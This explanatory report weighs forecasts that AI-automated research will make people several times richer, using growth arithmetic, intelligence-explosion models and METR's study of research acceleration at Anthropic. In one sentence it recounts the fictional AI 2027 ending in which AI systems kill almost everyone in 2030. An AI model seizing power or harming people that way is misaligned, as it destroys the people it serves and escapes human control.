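# AI-Automated Research and Living Standards over the Next Two Decades

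## What is being claimed, and how large are the numbers?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for part of the research that leads to better ones, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies expect it to lead to machines that can do most human work, making the average person several times richer within ten or twenty years. Many economists expect a much smaller gain. Some of those economists expect equally capable machines, so the dispute is only partly about what AI will be able to do.

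In the optimistic forecast, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, and AI then improves faster than people alone could have improved it. The better systems go on to automate research in other fields and a large share of ordinary work, so the economy produces more. Finally, people live better because they can consume more and because some of the new inventions, such as medicines, improve life directly.

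Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. The feedback loop will fade out if advances in AI become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. AI may also become very good at AI research but remain mediocre at most other things. A model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, described in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, implies that automating research may not do much for the economy if it speeds up only such narrow abilities. Even broadly capable AI may add little to output for a long time if firms adopt it slowly, or if the tasks people still do slow down the rest.

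Higher output need not make anyone better off. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, most of the new factory capacity of 2028 goes into building more factories and some of it into weapons. In 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. Living standards can also rise without much growth in output. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* suggests that extra years of healthy life from AI-aided medical research could matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth.

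### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. GDP per person is that value, corrected for inflation and divided by the population. A country of 10 million people that produces $500 billion a year has a GDP per person of $50,000. GDP per person is an average, so it can rise while most people's incomes stay the same.

Economists commonly trace output to labour, capital and total factor productivity, as the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the equipment, buildings and software they do it with. Suppose a bakery's staff work 200 hours a week and bake 4,000 loaves. Their labour productivity, or output per hour, is 20 loaves. If the owner buys another oven and the same staff now bake 5,000 loaves in the same hours, labour productivity rises to 25. Total factor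 productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by less or not at all, because the bakery now uses more capital. If the staff instead find a way to bake 5,000 loaves in the same hours with the old ovens, both measures rise by a quarter. A good idea raises output without using more labour or capital, which is why research features so prominently in theories of growth.

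The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. If the bakery has $10,000 a week left after paying for flour and electricity, and pays $6,000 of it in wages, its labour share is 60%. The other $4,000 goes to the owners of the capital.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If cutting the price of bread by 1% raises sales by 2%, the elasticity of sales to price is −2, which is negative because sales rise when the price falls. Growth models use elasticities for research too. If 1% more research effort yields 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the effort raises discoveries by about 41%.

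In these terms, the optimists claim that capital will soon start doing work that labour does now. An AI system that does research is capital, and a company can install computers much faster than a country can raise and educate scientists.

### The 2% record and the arithmetic of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a nearly twentyfold increase. The economist Charles Jones starts from this record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks faster growth is "distinctly possible" but has to explain why it has not happened before. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and several of them automated part of research through better scientific instruments. Yet the growth rate hardly changed. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors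 as people had access to in the 1970s, but people's productivity has risen by far less.

The 2% growth rate of the past 150 years does not rule out a technology that changes it, and 150 years is a short part of economic history. In a talk on the same material, Jones raises the possibility that growth would have slowed below 2% without the great inventions. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the growth of world output sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output increased everything that produces output, including the number of people. This feedback weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems can stand in for people, higher output could again expand the workforce, and growth might speed up again.

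Davidson calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year. In much of the literature, the term instead means growth whose yearly rate keeps rising.

Small differences in yearly growth rates compound into large differences over time. If GDP per person grows at a constant yearly rate *g*, then after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level.

| Yearly growth in GDP per person | Times richer after 15 years | Times richer after 20 years | Years needed to double |
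|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.49 | 35 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 15% | 8.1 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 51 | 190 | 2.6 |

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend using such a table backwards, by first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, yet they consider 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They call that growth massive but decline to present it as a forecast.

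The same method gives the growth needed to become "several times richer" in 20 years. A threefold gain requires growth of 5.6% a year, roughly three times the historical rate, and a fivefold gain requires 8.4%, roughly four times the historical rate.

The table also assumes that the higher rates begin at once, and a delay of some years would remove most of the gain over twenty years. If growth stays at 2% for ten years while AI spreads and then jumps to 15% for the next ten, people end up 4.9 times richer rather than 16 times. To still reach 16 times by the end of the twenty years, growth in the second decade would have to average about 30%.

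### From Good's argument to "Situational Awareness"

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the classic version of the chain's first step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to this paper.

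Good's argument shows that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself, but not by how much or how quickly. A series of ever smaller improvements would satisfy every premise. Good gave no growth figure, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of such predictions, lists this one as wrong. The missed date does not refute the argument, which did not depend on it.

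Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave newer dates and a growth rate in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that AI systems would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and that the US government would set up a formal project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence to give whoever held it a decisive advantage in the 2030s. Moll and Imas quote his forecast that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". The bottom row of the table corresponds to 30% annual growth that begins today and lasts.

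The dates for most of these steps have not yet arrived. Around June 2026, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* marked the 2027 milestone as open because AI coding was strong but nobody had demonstrated a system that does research from start to finish on its own. It found that national security agencies were increasingly involved but that there was no government project. A running tally posted in the comments on *How Did Leopold Do* in spring 2026 counted AI capability, training scale and capital spending as on track. It graded as wrong Aschenbrenner's prediction that openly available models would fade, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models.

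The evidence on revenue is less clear. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue reaching an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in the spring was $60 billion. But AI revenue grew very fast in the following months. By summer, SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold since the start of the year, according to Windfall Trust. The spring judgment that AI revenue was clearly falling short of Aschenbrenner's figure may therefore be too harsh.

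### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives the most detailed sequence of events. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. For each stage, Kokotajlo and colleagues give a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which means better methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

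| Date in the scenario | What happens at OpenBrain | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants help with coding and research | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | AI is almost as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | AI codes better than the best human engineer, cheaply and in many copies | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
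| August 2027 | AI does every AI research task better than the best humans | 25 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of a new system do the research | 50 times |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | no figure |

In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026 while the job market for junior software engineers falls into turmoil, and by July 2027 companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. *AI 2027* gives no percentages for the growth of total output. It describes GDP as "ballooning" in December 2027 and its growth as "stratospheric" in 2028. The closest it comes to a figure is for special zones in which AI systems direct the building of factories and robots. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even without outside trade. That rate applies to the new factories,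 not the whole country. By 2029, the year before the massacre, poverty has ended and most people either go through the motions of a job or live on a very generous basic income. In the alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down in late 2027 to make its systems trustworthy, and people stay in control of a robot economy that grows about as fast.

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches people in every area, but their median estimates were later. They also thought events during 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

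The scenario's accuracy so far depends on how it is measured. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February 2026 that the quantities they could check had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75% using data up to July. At 65%, AI would progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. In an outside count from April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, 27 of 53 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, and the other 22 were either only beginning to show or not yet testable.

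Then in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that basis Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place reality five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them now expect that during 2027 a company will come to prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. The two results can both be right, because the February grading averages many measures, while the November estimate concerns the speed of research at one company. That estimate is also loose, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR relied on most.

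Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

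That record is respectable, but it concerns what AI can do. It supports the first step of the chain and, to some extent, the second. Predictions of explosive growth in the 2020s or 2030s can't be tested yet, because the growth figures in these scenarios are all for the end of 2027 or later, or have no date.

### "Plan A"

The largest growth figures come from a scenario in which governments hold AI back. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", sets out Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone, but the United States and China agree to limit computing power and AI research, which delays it until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview about the plan, the group gives something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

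Windfall Trust reports that the economy grows by 50% in 2032 under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox give about 85% by 2032 or 2033. A reader's comment below the announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out to an average of 70% a year. The figures may refer to different years or different economies. All are far above anything in the compounding table, and above any growth rate a large economy has ever sustained.

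The growth comes from increasing numbers of AI systems and robots. The AI systems work like human experts but are cheaper and faster, and their number doubles once or twice a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, quotes a total permitted in the United States in 2032 of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a standard AI chip. Countries may increase robot and chip production no more than fourfold a year. Buyers compete for the permits, and the proceeds pay for a dividend to every citizen. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

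Recursive self-improvement plays almost no part in Plan A's growth, and avoiding it is one of the plan's main aims. Once AI can replace most workers, the scenario needs only more copies of the AI and more robots, so its growth depends mostly on the later steps of the chain. Its assumptions about those steps are strong: AI can soon replace people in research and development, and work that customers want a human to do contributes almost nothing to output. Windfall Trust judges that these choices "assume away most economic frictions". Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the 50% figure and the speed at which AI spreads through the economy. The critical review predicts that the cap on robots will slow growth significantly, and says the permit price of about $200,000 per robot is probably too low given the scenario's own premises.

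### Amodei's estimate and Jones's two scenarios

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects technology nearly as dramatic but gives a lower growth rate. Moll and Imas report that he said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Twenty years of growth at that rate would make people between 6.7 and 16 times richer. He has in mind a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI systems that together amount to a new nation of highly intelligent people. In a statement reproduced in *AI 2027*, he said these systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

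Others at Anthropic have given both lower and higher estimates. In a working paper from the company's research institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) reach 15% growth by 2030 only in a scenario they label extreme, and in their modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but in the words they quote, Douglas does not say how long a doubling would take. The economy would also double during the decade at 10% growth.

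Charles Jones describes two scenarios rather than choosing a number. In the accelerating one, AI agents automate most programming within about a decade. Better algorithms and better agents improve each other until billions of virtual research assistants are each working a hundred times faster than a person. They invent better chips, robots and medicines, the robots take over physical work, and growth rates rise substantially over 25 years. Jones can point to an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which by early 2026 had outscored every human candidate on the company's two-hour coding exam.

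In the other sequence, AI keeps growth at 2% a year for a while longer, as earlier ideas have done. People have been automating work for 150 years without any lasting acceleration in growth. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and AI may take as long. At that rate of growth, people would still be about one and a half times as rich after 20 years.

Jones's own forecast combines elements of both scenarios. Growth could explode, "but slowly", because production depends on weak links, which are slowly improving tasks that limit what the fast ones can achieve. Large gains therefore have to wait until machines can do nearly all the tasks. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. If this is right, growth will stay near 2% for some time whether or not AI is going to transform the economy.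 An ordinary GDP figure for 2026 or 2027 is therefore to be expected in both scenarios and would do little to distinguish them.

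## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

The simplest model of AI that improves AI has one equation. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, and suppose that

rate of improvement = *S*^*e*

Better software does more research, so *S* drives its own growth. The exponent *e* is an elasticity, meaning that if *S* rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about *e*%. The table starts from *S* = 1 and compares three values of *e*.

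| Time | *S* if *e* = 0.5 | *S* if *e* = 1 | *S* if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Software keeps improving in every column. With *e* = 0.5, its percentage growth rate falls by a third over the first unit of time and keeps falling. With *e* = 1, the growth rate stays the same, so growth is exponential. With *e* = 1.5, the growth rate doubles over the first unit of time, and *S* becomes infinite at time 2.

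AI does all of the research in each column, so full automation is not enough for the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that ideas may become harder to find. If that happens faster than the AI researchers improve, *e* is below 1 and progress slows down.

### The research equation

Most recent models build on an equation for research in general, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

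rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of improvement by 62% rather than 100%. Doubling *S* raises that rate by only 41%, so the percentage growth rate of *S* falls by 29%.

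If the number of researchers stays constant, *e* equals 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that *e* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), also put *e* below 1 as long as better AI does not add to the research effort.

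### Adding AI to the research team

Cunningham and colleagues extend this equation. They measure *S* as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs only half the computing power to train an equally capable model. For models at the level of GPT-2, an early language model, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. More efficient algorithms and more computing power for training produce more capable AI, which then works alongside human researchers on the next algorithms.

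Algorithms now affect their own rate of improvement in two ways. They do so directly, as in Jones's equation, and they also do so by making AI more capable, which helps research. The strength of the loop through capability is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth speeds up if the direct effect and the loop add up to more than 1:

direct elasticity + (elasticity of capability to algorithms × elasticity of research to capability) > 1

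Suppose that 1% better algorithms directly raise the rate of improvement by 0.4% and make AI 2% more capable. If 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.2%, the loop contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.2 rises to 0.35, the loop contributes 0.7. The total is 1.1, and growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration can begin while people still do part of the research. It can also end, because the elasticities change as AI improves. Their rough September 2026 calibration suggests that the feedback loop of AI improving AI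 is getting stronger but is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

Once AI does all of the research, the threshold depends only on λ and β. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *S*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that the exponent *e* then rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, but with AI researchers it can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the growing research effort outweighs the difficulty (λ > β). In the earlier example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, automation raises *e* from 0.5 to 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, *e* reaches only 0.8 and progress fades after full automation.

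In this version of the model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### What past progress implies

Researchers often write the condition λ > β as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known recent review of the evidence, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain, and for two of the subfields the 90% range extends well below 1.

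Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, then calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They assume that algorithmic efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, compared with about 40 months at today's pace. By the end of those 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite less than two months later, so the model must break down before then.

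The estimated λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. With the same *r* but λ = 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

A larger problem is that computing power grew rapidly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied. Some of the progress that their method attributes to researchers may have come from the additional chips. If so, *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Their count of researchers is also crude, since it includes everyone who published a paper in the field. But *r* could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more intelligent researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

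### Experiments need computing power

AI labour could become plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed as much computing power as today's systems. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that the company's chips can generate each day by the 500,000 tokens that AI uses for a day's worth of research. But researchers must also test their ideas, usually by training models, and all 20 million would have to do this on the same chips.

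Whether this stops the acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing and designing them better, and the threshold remains λ > β. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort. Acceleration then requires ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could also produce an intelligence explosion.

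Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. But useful experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of near-full-size experiments it allows, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

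Both figures are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of the computing power for research and development. The favourable result also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

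The usual reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. Developers already extrapolate from very small models, so Chan and colleagues consider such improvements plausible, but they call for more data.

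### Gains that appear only at large scale

Limited computing power could also make new algorithms less valuable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual estimate, that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing individual innovations from a small language model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Together, the innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

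Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to an early Transformer yields a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain the researchers can account for. A developer whose computing power had stayed low would have gained little from either change.

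If this pattern holds, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips will make slower progress than expected from the historical record. But this extrapolates a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the multipliers are sensitive to the measured difference between the two designs. The study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to language models. In the historical data, Ho and colleagues found hardly any progress of the kind that grows with scale, but algorithms and computing power improved together in those years, so their effects are hard to separate.

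Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale but suggest that future progress might not. Companies expected more chips every year, so they had little incentive to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number. AI researchers limited to fixed computing power would look for such algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The argument is reasonable, but there may not be enough of these algorithms to find.

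### Data and low ceilings

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, new text will probably appear too slowly after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Developers now get around this limit in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The method suits AI research well because an AI system can change training code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to limit what the resulting systems can do in other fields than to stop AI from improving algorithms.

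AI may also be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, in which case progress would speed up only temporarily. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power in training and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Some tasks also have a natural ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, so its efficiency can at most double.

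In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human labour declined much less. This was one task with one generation of agents, so newer systems may get further. AI could also take over the harder tasks before the easy gains run out. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

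### The time each generation takes

A large training run can last three months or more, and a better training method does not produce better AI researchers until a run that uses it is finished. The equations above ignore this delay. Ord replaces continuous growth with separate generations of AI, each of which builds the next. If *e* is 2 and *S* starts at 1, *S* reaches infinity at time 1 in the continuous equation. With separate generations that each take one unit of time, *S* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and exceeds three million at time 5. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *S* never becomes infinite.

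To reach infinity in finite time, AI would have to complete infinitely many generations, so the time per generation would have to shrink towards zero. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generations can become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while generations shorten and then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate. Eventually it would level off as AI approached some limit.

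*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar speed limit using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If it is 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% per development cycle, no matter how many researchers a company adds. The number can exceed 1 for the whole industry even if it is below 1 at every company, because companies learn from each other.

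Developers can shorten the retraining cycle by upgrading an existing model several times instead of training a new one, and by using more efficient methods that need less training to reach a given capability. It is unclear how far either approach can go. Retraining time therefore rules out the literal infinity in the equations but still allows very fast progress. Ord notes that if AI research ran at a constant ten times the speed of human researchers, it would produce a decade of progress every year without any explosion.

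He also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion will happen. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence that it will, but the outcome depends on the elasticity at levels of AI that nobody has observed.

### How large the acceleration could be

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate the acceleration that software alone could drive. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that the resulting acceleration would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including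 the contribution of additional computing power.

These probabilities come from a simulation that repeatedly draws uncertain inputs at random. One crucial input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, because the acceleration has to end there. Part of this input comes from asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its two authors agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is far greater than the simulation allows for. A wider range would make a very large explosion more likely. The 60% and 20% are best read as informed guesses, and they don't measure how much of the progress would be useful outside AI research.

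### Narrow and broad capability

The models so far treat capability as a single quantity, but Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two kinds. Narrow capability is the ability to find better algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to do the work that people pay for. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on broad capability. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in most jobs grew slowly.

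For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it by enough. Suppose the elasticities for algorithms add up to 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that broad capability benefits less as algorithms improve, with its elasticity to algorithms falling by 0.3% for every 1% improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add this change to the sum, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Broad capability then still grows, but more and more slowly.

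Such a split is plausible because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the result. A better training algorithm reaches the same performance with less computing power, and a program can measure that within hours. Nobody can check a business strategy or a difficult negotiation so easily. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current AI designs good at tasks whose results are hard to rate cleanly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. They imagine solutions to old problems in mathematics and new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

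They admit that the division is a strong simplification. Programming work is easy to check, and programming is a large industry, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy. Progress could also spill over into broad capability. An AI system that only searches for better algorithms might discover one that lets models learn new tasks from a few examples while they work, which would remove much of the data shortage.

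## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and measure of success.

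### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

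The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of AI capability. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 estimate may be lower because the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

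The estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos in 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. That explanation is hard to defend when the newer internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and Anthropic's researchers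 described only "signs of life".

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. Counting this growth in computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. An explanation of why Anthropic sped up might still credit AI with the extra experiments, because AI made them worth buying. But Tadepalli's lower share is more relevant to whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because it would then have to continue without additional computing power.

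Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. Partway through the study, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. METR could at least publicly describe the analysis behind the 1.9 figure, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

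### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

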